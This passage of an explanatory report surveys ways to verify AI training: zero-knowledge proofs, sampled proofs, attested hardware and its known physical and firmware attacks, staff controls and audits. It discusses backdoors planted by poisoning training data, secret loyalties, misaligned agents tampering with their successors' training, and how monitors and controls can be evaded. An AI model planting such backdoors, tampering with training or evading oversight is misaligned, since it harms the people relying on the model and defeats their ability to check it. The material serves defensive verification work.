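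The prover first turns every number into a whole number by multiplying it by 2^16 and rounding. It then calculates in a finite field, keeping only the remainder of each result after dividing by a very large prime. Addition and multiplication are exact there. The prover then commits to the batch of data, the weights and the intermediate results.

For a layer with input *X*, weights *W* and output *A*, an honest training step has to satisfy these equations:

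forward pass: *Z* = *XW* and *A* = ReLU(*Z*)

backward pass: *G_Z* = *G_A* where *Z* is positive and 0 elsewhere; *G_W* = *X*ᵀ*G_Z*; *G_X* = *G_Z* *W*ᵀ

update: new *W* = *W* − learning rate × *G_W*

Each *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the quantity in its subscript. The layer receives *G_A* from the layer after it and passes *G_X* to the layer before it.

ReLU is awkward because it isn't made of additions and multiplications. Sun and colleagues have the prover supply two extra values for each entry of *Z*: its size |*Z*|, and a digit *S* that is 1 if the entry is positive and 0 if it is negative. The awkward steps then become ordinary equations:

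*Z* = |*Z*|(2*S* − 1), *A* = |*Z*|*S*, *G_Z* = *G_A* *S*

The prover also has to show that *S* is always 0 or 1 and that |*Z*| is never negative. For more complicated functions, Liao and colleagues use a public table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that each of its secret pairs appears in the table.

Most of the computation is in the matrix products. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check them without recomputing them. For example, the prover might commit to the lists (3, 2) and (5, 4) and claim that 3 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 23.

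1. The prover treats each list as a line. The line *a*(*x*) = 3 − *x* gives 3 at *x* = 0 and 2 at *x* = 1, and *b*(*x*) = 5 − *x* gives 5 and 4.
2. The prover sends the product of the lines, *g*(*x*) = *x*² − 8*x* + 15. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 15 + 8 = 23.
3. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 10, and calculates *g*(10) = 35. The prover has to show that its commitments give *a*(10) = −7 and *b*(10) = −5, whose product is also 35.

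A prover who claimed 24 would have to send a different *g*. Two different quadratic curves meet in at most two points, and the verifier picks *x* from a field of about 2^255 numbers, so the verifier would almost certainly detect the lie. Each doubling of the list's length adds one round, so a list of 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds. In the zero-knowledge version, the prover also masks the values it reveals.

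The prover links the steps of a run by using each step's commitment to the new weights as the next step's commitment to the old weights. If the proofs cover every step, the trainer can't add an undeclared batch to the run.

### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. Their dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. After about an hour of preparation, the prover needed less than ten minutes and the verifier half a minute. The bank's million applications, with five fields each, contain far fewer numbers, so a proof for a simple loan classifier is probably already practical.

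Sun and colleagues then tested a network with eight hidden layers and 10 million weights. Proving the calculations in their original order took 49 seconds per training step on one GPU. But once the prover has committed to the intermediate results, it can prove similar operations from different layers together, which cut the time to 6.2 seconds. Combining 1,024 steps in the same way cut it to 0.86 seconds per step, but the prover must then store the results of all those steps. The verifier needed 0.19 seconds per step, so a long run still takes a long time to check.

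Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, solved that last problem. In their system, Kaizen, each new proof also confirms that the previous proof was valid, so the latest one covers the whole run. That proof is 1.36 megabytes, and the verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second, however many steps there were. Generating the proofs is slow, though. Each step took 22 minutes for VGG-11, an image classifier that also has about 10 million weights but does much more arithmetic with each. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, quote a later figure of about 15 minutes. At 22 minutes per step, a run of 78,000 steps, like those in the first proof-of-learning experiments, would take more than three years to prove.

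Liao and colleagues handle much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning. Their system, later renamed VeriLoRA, covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for models of up to 13 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put its proving time for the largest model at about 250 seconds per step, which would come to about three days for 1,000 steps. The original model enters the proof as a committed input, so the proof would not reveal a backdoor already in that model.

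Liang and colleagues report about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, which they got by adding up separately timed operations. In their method, the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves how well the model does on it. This stops the trainer from adjusting the model to suit the test. Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't prove training. The result is still product evidence, and the backdoored classifier *h′* would get the same score as *h*.

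### Exact numbers and rounded ones

All these proofs use exact arithmetic, whereas GPUs normally train large models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. The same recipe therefore gives different weights in the two kinds of arithmetic. A developer can avoid the mismatch by training in whole numbers, as Sun and colleagues do, but would lose the speed of hardware built for floating-point training. If the developer instead trains in floating-point arithmetic and proves the training in exact arithmetic, the proof is about a slightly different model. If the bank accepts the difference, the company can exploit that tolerance, as in proof-of-learning.

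Proving the rounded calculation itself takes a lot of computation. Shortcuts like the sumcheck protocol rely on rules of exact arithmetic that rounding breaks, so an honest prover would fail the check. The prover must instead show that it rounded correctly after each multiplication and addition, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate takes about 90 small equations each time. Llama 3.1 uses matrix products that would each need about 5 × 10^13 equations. At the speed the researchers assume, 1,024 GPUs would take about 14 hours to prove one such product.

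According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training. For a $100 million training run, that would be $50 trillion.

### Proving a random sample of the work

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to verify the pretraining of very large models. The developer trains on ordinary GPUs in floating-point arithmetic and proves only randomly chosen parts of the calculation:

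1. Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the network and the training procedure. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves that it carried out one full training step on them as specified.
3. During the run, which has to be deterministic, the trainer hashes six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. It publishes the hashes as a chain, so that it can't change one later without changing all those after it.
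4. Network taps, devices that the auditor attaches to the cables between machines, hash the traffic. Without this independent record, the trainer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place.
5. After the run, the auditor signs the end of the chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
6. The trainer repeats those parts on its GPUs. It then proves that the results agree with the specification, the published hashes and, for anything that crossed the network, the taps' records.

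Even within a chosen matrix product, the trainer proves only 4,605 random entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10^−20. If 0.01% are wrong, that chance rises to 63%. Nobody has worked out how few wrong entries an attacker would need to plant a backdoor.

For a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the trainer's costs would rise by 2 to 10%. Most of the increase comes from making training deterministic, and the rest comes from hashing, whose cost they estimated but did not measure. The proofs would add about $326,000, which would pay for 10,000 checks of a single operation, 600 checks of one or a few layers, and ten checks of a full step.

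The 2–10% figure and the 500,000-fold estimate are for different levels of assurance. The 2–10% figure covers keeping records of the whole run and proving a small part of it. A full-step proof would cost about $14,000, so proving all 100,000 steps of such a run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the cost of the training. Even those proofs would cover only a sample of the numbers within each step.

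Nobody has built the complete system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. They list thirteen open problems and think a working version is about three years away. The riskiest problem is that nobody has yet proved the full backward pass of a language model in floating-point arithmetic, even for a model with a million weights. If that turned out to be impractical, they would have to redesign the protocol. The taps also can't capture traffic between GPUs inside the same machine, and there is no standard way to match the bytes on a cable with the numbers in the calculation.

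The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models, use this architecture. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning either, where the proof would also have to show that the model generated the answers it then trained on.

### What happens to a single tampered step

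Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling has the same limit here as in spot checks by replay. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 training steps, a single tampered step has a 99% chance of going undetected.

The $326,000 budget gives even less protection against an undeclared batch. Any given step has only a 0.01% chance of a full check. The smaller checks would reach about a tenth of the steps, but most would cover only one operation. If the trainer had put doctored documents into a step, the arithmetic in the middle layers would still be correct, so only a check that compares the step's input with the committed dataset could reveal them. Checking an input costs much less than checking a matrix product, so an auditor worried about backdoors should spend more of the budget on inputs, but a random check of a large batch could still miss a few bad documents.

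A dishonest trainer could blame small deliberate changes on hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and they don't yet know how to tell these errors from small deliberate changes.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof that covered every step would establish premise 3, that the run was faithful. It would also establish premise 4 if the bank received the weights and checked them against the final commitment. If the company kept the weights and only answered queries, the bank would need a proof for each answer too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

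In one respect, a proof is stronger than a replay with the company's own compiler, because it compares the results with the specified arithmetic. If the compiler had changed any results the proof covers, the proof would fail. The bank would still have to trust the software that checks the proof.

Like a replay, a proof doesn't test premise 1, so it can't rule out that the committed inputs were already poisoned. Zero knowledge makes poisoning harder to discover because the bank can't read the data. Lamerton and Roger's monitor found poisoned transcripts by reading them, which a verifier who holds only a commitment cannot do. The 2026 proposal also keeps the network's design secret, so the specification could hide an architectural backdoor. Its basic version also doesn't prove how the trainer chose the starting weights.

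The trainer can make up for some of this by proving additional claims about the hidden inputs. It could prove, for example, that the starting weights came from an agreed seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design also allows claims about the total amount of computation, the absence of a reinforcement learning phase, and the share of the dataset that a public filter flags.

The trainer would establish the share of suspicious documents by running the filter on a random sample inside the proof. This could show that fewer than one document in a thousand is suspicious, but a sample of practical size could not rule out 250 suspicious documents in a billion. To prove that every document passed, the trainer would have to run the filter on all of them inside the proof, which is more realistic if the filter is a list of banned phrases than if it is a large neural network. The trainer could commit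 to the filter without revealing it, to keep attackers from studying it, but then the auditor wouldn't know what it looks for.

The bank may be able to ask for something stronger, because it has its own records of past lending decisions. If it committed to them before training, the company could prove that it had used every one of them, with the original labels, and nothing else. The proof still wouldn't protect the bank against a loan officer who had falsified decisions before they entered the records. Similarly, Allen and colleagues point out that a proof can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report was right.

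## Training inside attested hardware

A proof of a whole training run takes a lot of computation because it has to work even if the bank doesn't trust the company's computers at all. If the bank trusts the chips in those computers, the chips can sign a record of the run with much less computation.

The company would train inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of protected area in which Atlas writes its provenance records. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs can join an isolated virtual machine, which makes the method usable for language models.

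### From launch to the release of the data

Suppose the company trains the loan classifier on a rented cloud machine, and the bank contributes its past lending decisions. The bank wants only the agreed training program to receive them. Attestation lets it check this from a distance:

1. The cloud machine loads the program into a new virtual machine. The processor hashes the memory as it does so, and the resulting hash is called the measurement.
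2. The bank sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the measurement and the version of its own built-in software, or firmware. It signs with an attestation key that nobody outside the hardware should know. The random number stops the company from reusing an old report.
3. Each GPU supplies its own report. An H100 also checks its firmware when it starts and runs only approved versions, as Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, explain.
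4. The bank checks the signatures. Each key comes with a certificate signed by a higher key, and the chain of certificates ends at a key belonging to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The bank compares the measurement with the one it has calculated from its own copy of the program.
6. If everything matches, the bank releases the key that decrypts the lending records, in a form that only this TEE can read.

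The key that encrypts the TEE's memory is temporary, so a run that may have to restart also needs a longer-lived key for its checkpoints. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes giving machines a shared key of this kind once they pass attestation.

### Signing the inputs and the result

The bank now knows which program started, but not what the company gave it to process, because the measurement covers the memory at launch and the training data may arrive later. Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *VerifiableFL* that such a report shows only that training began from a known state. The company could pass attestation and then feed the program doctored applications. It could also train the clean classifier *h* in the TEE and deliver the backdoored *h′* from another machine.

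To prevent both, the program has to hash what it reads and what it produces, and the chip has to sign those hashes as well. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built a system that does this with SGX. Its training program outputs the finished model with a signature that binds the hashes of the weights, the network's design and the training data. The bank compares these hashes with the files it has received and with the declared recipe, and either trick would produce a mismatch.

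The program hashes each data file while reading it into memory, so the operator cannot give it one file for hashing and another for training. The software that runs the program also restricts which files it can open. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found that most projects leave some code file off their lists of inputs. Here, a program that needed an unlisted file would fail to open it, which supports premise 2, that the recipe is complete. However, the software does not check files classed as "allowed". Laminator hashes its input data separately, but the bank would have to make sure that nothing else that affects training is loaded as an allowed file.

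Duddu and colleagues use the same method for other statements about a model. One program can sign a statistic about the dataset, such as the share of women in it, and another can sign the model's accuracy on a given test set. The verifier keeps a list of which program may sign which kind of statement. Neither statement would reveal a backdoor, because a few hundred doctored records would hardly change the statistic and *h′* passes accuracy tests. A signed statement that a given answer came from a given model is more useful. If the company keeps the weights and only answers queries, such statements let the bank check that each answer came from the model whose training the TEE recorded.

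Duddu and colleagues tested the system on six models that had from about 12,000 to 14.7 million weights. Two of them used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, a task much like the bank's.

### A record for each stage of the work

Guo and colleagues designed VerifiableFL for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Ten banks could build a joint loan classifier this way. In each round, every bank trains the current model on its own records and sends the new weights to a coordinator, which averages them and sends the result back. A bank could skip a step or send altered weights, and the coordinator could leave some banks out.

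VerifiableFL therefore runs each operation in a separate isolated environment and produces a signed record with the hashes of its inputs, its code and its outputs. A dataset appears in the record as the root of a Merkle tree, and the system checks every block it reads from the disk against that tree. An auditor then links two records wherever an output of one has the same hash as an input of the other. If everyone followed the protocol, the links form an unbroken path from the datasets to the final model. Departures leave different traces:

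| What a participant does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the training code | A code hash that is not on the approved list |
| Alters weights on the way to the coordinator | An input that matches no recorded output |
| Skips a step, such as filtering the data | A missing record, or a link that bypasses the step |
| Changes the dataset between rounds | A different Merkle root |

The auditor can do all this without seeing the data.

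The same approach would suit a single company's long training run. Long runs restart after crashes, and at each restart someone with access to the storage could replace the checkpoint. If each stretch of training had a signed record of the checkpoints it read and wrote, a replacement would show up as a mismatch between one record and the next.

Guo and colleagues' system took 3 milliseconds to sign a record and 0.69 seconds to hash a gigabyte. At that speed, hashing a 28-gigabyte checkpoint of the smaller Olmo 3 model would take about 19 seconds. Hashing a checkpoint after every update would add about ten months to the run, but hashing one every thousand updates would add less than eight hours. Every thousand updates is often enough here because the TEE protects the updates in between.

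The record covers every step, unlike a spot check. The bank also doesn't have to repeat any training, so the company can use ordinary software that rounds numbers differently from run to run.

A record proves only that the code produced that output from those inputs at least once. If the code draws random numbers, the company could run it many times and submit only the record of the result it prefers. A seed that the company cannot choose would prevent this. Even without such a seed, repeated runs would practically never produce the patterned random numbers that Goldwasser's and Bogdanov's backdoors rely on, as long as the attested code drew the numbers itself.

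Guo and colleagues tested VerifiableFL with four participants. It increased training time by less than 10% for five models, the largest being a version of GPT-2 with 137 million weights, and by 29% for LeNet, a tiny image classifier that spends so little time training that the fixed delays add noticeably to the total. The full design needs a change to the firmware of AMD's security processor, which AMD doesn't allow outsiders to make. The prototype used a software stand-in for that processor.

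### What confidential training costs

Training a large model takes many GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The operator could read or alter this traffic, so the GPUs have to encrypt it. Two studies found very different overheads for this encryption.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied data-parallel training. In this method every GPU holds a complete copy of the model, computes gradients on its own share of the batch, and then combines them with everyone else's. The GPUs pass pieces of the gradients around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each exchange takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and in every step a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If one update needs *k* exchanges, each GPU performs

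4*k*(*n* − 1)

cryptographic operations. GPT-2-XL, the largest model in the study, needs 142 exchanges per update, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs.

With encryption, an update on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Lee and colleagues then sent the gradients in fewer, larger bundles, which reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about threefold. Memory limits also contributed to the slowdown, because with this model each GPU could process only one example of text at a time and so did little computation between exchanges.

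Asad and Grunseid found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that training on eight GPUs took only about 10 to 13% longer with confidential computing enabled.

| | Lee and colleagues | Asad and Grunseid |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | June 2026 |
| Encryption between GPUs | Imitated with the researchers' own software | NVIDIA's own |
| Largest model | GPT-2-XL, about 1.5 billion weights | About 43 billion weights |
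| Division of work | Each GPU holds the whole model | Each GPU holds part of the model |
| Slowdown on four GPUs | 8.68 times on average; 41.6 times for GPT-2-XL, about 3 after tuning | Not measured for training |
| Slowdown on eight GPUs | 16 times on average; 81.8 times for GPT-2-XL, before tuning | 13% for a standard model, 11% for a mixture-of-experts model |

The results differ partly because the two studies measured different systems. NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs when Lee and colleagues did their work, so they wrote their own encryption code. They checked it against a real H100, but only with a single GPU, so there was no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid measured NVIDIA's own system, in which encryption took only about 10 to 18% of the bandwidth between GPUs. The slowdown also depends on how the work is divided. When Lee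 and colleagues split GPT-2-XL between two GPUs instead of copying it to each, the slowdown was only 21%.

The lower figure comes from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing. They measured speed but did not test whether the protection works. The overhead rose to 24% when they trained in 8-bit arithmetic, a format that developers use to save time. They also used a single machine, while the larger Olmo 3 run would have filled up to 128 machines of that size.

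The slowdown could be considerably larger when training spans several machines. Network cards normally move data directly into and out of GPU memory, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead go through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted connection that Asad and Grunseid found to be 15 to 19 times slower than an unencrypted one. An upcoming standard would let network cards join the protected area, but the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet available for their system.

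If the 10 to 13% overhead held for a large cluster, it would add $10 million to $13 million to a $100 million run, far less than the cost of repeating the run. That is more than the 2 to 10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate for proving random samples of a run, but the signed record would cover every update.

### Who has to be trusted

Attestation requires the bank to trust several groups of people on whom a cryptographic proof does not depend.

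The first is the chip's manufacturer. Every certificate chain ends at the manufacturer's key, so whoever controls that key could certify a fake chip that has no protection. The bank has no practical way to detect this. The risk matters most when governments check each other's training runs, since one may suspect that the other can pressure the manufacturer. An auditor's own network taps reduce the dependence on the manufacturer.

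Firmware developers can undermine attestation by accident. In February, AMD (2026) published fixes for flaws in its server processors, at least one of which could have let a privileged attacker compromise the integrity of protected data. Tom's Hardware reports that in April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in SEV-SNP that let a malicious cloud provider change protected memory and forge attestation reports using software alone.

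The bank can require a firmware version in which the known flaws are fixed, because the report includes the version number, but this does not protect older records. If the company trained its model in 2025 and somebody discovers a flaw in 2026, a forger could have used the flaw before anyone else knew about it. The bank would then have to treat the record as weaker evidence than it was when it was signed.

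Attestation also requires trust in the people who wrote the training program. A matching measurement shows that the agreed program ran, but not that the program is free of bugs or hidden instructions. Neither attestation nor a replay would detect a doctored compiler that both parties use.

### Physical access to the machine

The bank also has to trust anyone who can open the machine and attach equipment to it. In 2025, two teams published attacks on SGX that use this kind of access, WireTap and Battering RAM, which affected third-generation Xeon server processors. Intel (2025) acknowledges that an attacker could use either one against SGX's attestation keys.

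A third attack, TEE.fail, followed in October 2025 and worked on newer hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. According to SecurityWeek, attackers could extract keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and use stolen attestation keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection.

Anyone with an attestation key can sign a report about any software, whether or not a TEE ever ran it. The company could train *h′* on an ordinary computer and then produce a valid-looking record showing that the clean recipe produced *h′*.

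Neither Intel nor AMD treats this as a fault to repair. Intel replied that physical attacks of this type remain outside what its technology is meant to stop, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to check how well the machines are physically protected. Owners can help by using their certificates to show which machines are theirs.

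Following that advice, the bank would first ask where the company trains. If it trains on its own premises, the company under suspicion physically controls the hardware, and attestation gives little protection if the company is determined and skilled. If it trains in a large cloud provider's data centre, it would need an accomplice on the provider's staff to get physical access. Attestation is more useful against an insider who can launch training runs but has no physical access to the machines, and against a remote hacker who has taken over the operating system.

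### Integrity with fewer secrets

Guo and colleagues can partly answer these attacks. Most published attacks on TEEs reveal data, but a bank worried about backdoors cares more about whether anybody changed the data. In April 2026, for example, researchers showed that a malicious cloud provider could infer sensitive information from virtual machines protected by TDX by observing how they use shared parts of the processor. Such a leak might expose loan applicants' private details, but it would not alter the classifier. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that careful programming can prevent the leak.

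When integrity depends on a secret, leaking that secret endangers integrity. SGX keeps its attestation key in the same kind of memory as other protected data, so an attacker who can read that memory may get the key and forge attestation reports. VerifiableFL's isolated environments contain no secrets. The attestation key stays in a separate security processor, and the auditor relies on signed hashes rather than encrypted connections to establish that nobody altered the data.

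Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that an attacker can divert one of these connections after the customer has attested the right server, sending the customer's data to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection and that none prevented the diversion. An attacker could steal the bank's lending records this way. But a signed record of the training run would still be valid, because it identifies the data and weights by their hashes, whatever route they took.

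Removing secrets doesn't help against an attacker who can change protected memory. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD accepts that an attacker with physical access and control of the system's software could compromise integrity as well as confidentiality, and again plans no fix. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a physical attack that can forge the attestation of a virtual machine under Intel's TDX. The hardware then signs a false statement with its genuine key, so protecting the key doesn't prevent the forgery.

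A bank that doubts the hardware can combine attestation with replay. The signed records commit the company to a checkpoint at the end of each stretch of training, so the bank can rerun a sample of stretches on its own machines. This may catch a forged record, but it has the same limits as any other spot check.

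## Auditing the developer's people and systems

A replay, a proof or an attested record can show that the company followed its declared recipe, but not that the recipe was free of backdoors. People at the company chose the data, wrote the code and decided which model to release. So the bank also needs to know who could change the recipe, who checked the changes, and whether anyone outside the company can verify what the company says about this.

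### Who might tamper

Banerjee and Aarne, who wrote their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, consider four kinds of attacker on the most advanced models:

- **Nation-states** are the likeliest, because they have the money, the motive and a record of sabotaging important technology.
- **Insiders** are moderately likely, since the threat of prosecution deters some of them. American espionage law clearly applies only when a foreign government is involved. In other cases prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, nobody has tested it against an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.
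- **Terrorist organisations** are moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, because most could manage only crude poisoning of public data.
- **Misaligned AI agents** are systems that have developed goals their developers did not intend. Such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably couldn't do this, but that models might soon be able to.

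They leave out ordinary criminals because ransomware pays better. That may be true of attacks on a general-purpose model, but a backdoor that gets any loan approved is worth money to whoever holds it, so the bank can't ignore criminals.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four kinds of defence and consider all of them underdeveloped. Developers can secure the infrastructure, audit the data, examine the finished model, and restrict and monitor the model in use. The last of these is known as AI control when the model may already be compromised. Most controls on staff belong to infrastructure security.

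### Controls inside the company

The table shows which of the five premises each control supports.

| Control | How it works | Premises | How an attacker might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | A second person must agree to each change to data or code and to each release | 1, 3 and 4 | Recruit the second person, or make the change look innocent |
| Tamper-evident logs | Storage that nobody can overwrite records every change and who approved it | 2, 3 and 4 | Use a route that nobody logs |
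| Separation of duties | People who prepare data cannot launch runs or replace weights | 1, 3 and 4 | Attack the one premise that the job gives access to |
| Vetting of staff | The company checks people before giving them access | 1 to 4, indirectly | Recruit someone who has already passed |
| Canary tests | Staff add known bad samples to the data to see whether the filters still catch them | 1 | Leave the filters alone and write data that they miss |

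How much two-person approval helps depends partly on who chooses the reviewer. Suppose 50 employees can approve changes to the data, and two of them are colluding. If they can choose their own reviewers, they will approve each other's changes. If software instead picks one of the other 49 employees at random, it will pick the accomplice about 2% of the time, and an honest colleague will review the change the rest of the time.

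Requiring an honest colleague's approval stops tampering only if the colleague recognises it, which is hard when the change is a relabelled loan application. Approval may prove only that a second person saw the change. If the backdoor is later discovered, investigators can still use the log to identify whom to question.

Banerjee and Aarne do not estimate what these controls would cost, but they expect many of them to slow researchers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Separating teams so that each knows only its own part of the data filters may make the filters worse, and it gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

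### When AI agents do the work

Controls designed for employees are less effective when AI agents do much of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. Agents at leading companies also generate and filter training data, so they could affect whether premise 1 holds.

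Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, which is at most about 0.0001% of all activity. The figures cover monitoring for harmful behaviour in general, so they don't measure how closely people check changes to the training pipeline. But they are a reason not to assume that a person has looked at any particular change.

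A second agent can review the first agent's work, but two copies of the same model are not independent reviewers, because they share any hidden loyalty the model has. A company could require a person, or at least a model from another developer, to approve anything that enters a training run. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, but the researchers expect companies to start delegating these to agents too.

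### When the company's leaders are the planters

A chief executive may be able to change the controls that an employee would have to get past. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), an ICML position paper, names company executives and hostile states as possible beneficiaries of a secret loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies company leaders and state actors as the greatest concern. Leaders have access to the training systems and to models without the usual safeguards, and they will be among the last people AI replaces.

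Banerjee and Aarne also want executives to get particular scrutiny, but they point out that junior engineers have more hands-on access and attract less attention. An executive who wanted a backdoor would usually need some of those engineers to build it, and any of them might report the plan. That risk of being reported is lower if the executive can use AI agents instead.

No one has shown that a company leader has planted a secret loyalty in a model. The nearest public example is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, by Kwon and colleagues, uses the case to illustrate what such a loyalty could look like, whether or not anyone intended this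 one. The case is weak evidence about hidden loyalties because ordinary users noticed the behavior.

Kwon and colleagues want companies to apply "zero trust" to the training pipeline, so that executives have to pass the same checks as everyone else to get access. They also warn that someone with access to the pipeline could compromise the system that monitors the model. In one experiment they cite, 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier. But somebody has to enforce zero trust, and a security team that reports to the chief executive is badly placed to refuse the chief executive. Outside auditors do not have that problem if they are given enough access.

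### How much an outside auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. It stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors see of the training | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment |
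| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of the logs and parts of the data | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All the data, the weights, and logs backed by cryptographic records | Compromised monitoring, or several parties working together |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with attested hardware, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

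Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level is designed to catch a company that is lying. In January 2026 they judged that the two higher levels were not yet feasible, though AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

At AAL-1, an auditor looking for a backdoor would have little besides tests of the model and the company's own claims. At AAL-2, the auditor could read some of the data, but a sample of practical size would probably miss 250 poisoned documents in a billion.

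AAL-3 auditors also track the company's computing power to find large training runs that it hasn't disclosed. This wouldn't reveal 250 extra documents that the company mixed into a disclosed run, because training on them takes almost no extra computation. To find them, the auditors would have to compare the batches used in training with the declared dataset. Auditing at the higher levels therefore depends on the same replays, proofs and attested records that verifiers use elsewhere. Auditors can also ask why a dataset is in the recipe, interview the people who chose it, and read the data that a zero-knowledge proof would hide.

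These levels describe the audit rather than the company's defences. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent that defines security levels for integrity. A system that stops people from copying weights may not stop an employee from adding poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary guidance for the whole process of building and running a model.

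### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no US state requires AI developers to have an independent audit of this kind. The first such requirement takes effect in Illinois on 1 January 2028, under a law the governor signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California and New York have passed laws on the same template but without the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that those two laws and the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

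The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to hire an auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Each company must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials and must assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

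The law only partly covers the integrity of training. The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which covers an employee who swaps *h* for *h′* before release. The requirement doesn't mention training data, and a change that the chief executive approved seems unlikely to count as unauthorised. A company could choose to address data poisoning in its framework, and the auditor would then have to check that it followed through.

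The law also concerns only very large harms, such as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Companies must report an unauthorised change to the weights as a safety incident if it leads to death or injury, so a company that found and removed a backdoor before anyone was hurt might not have to tell the state. The bank's loan classifier is far too small for the law to apply, so the bank would have to write a right to audit into the contract.

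### A buyer that distrusted the developer

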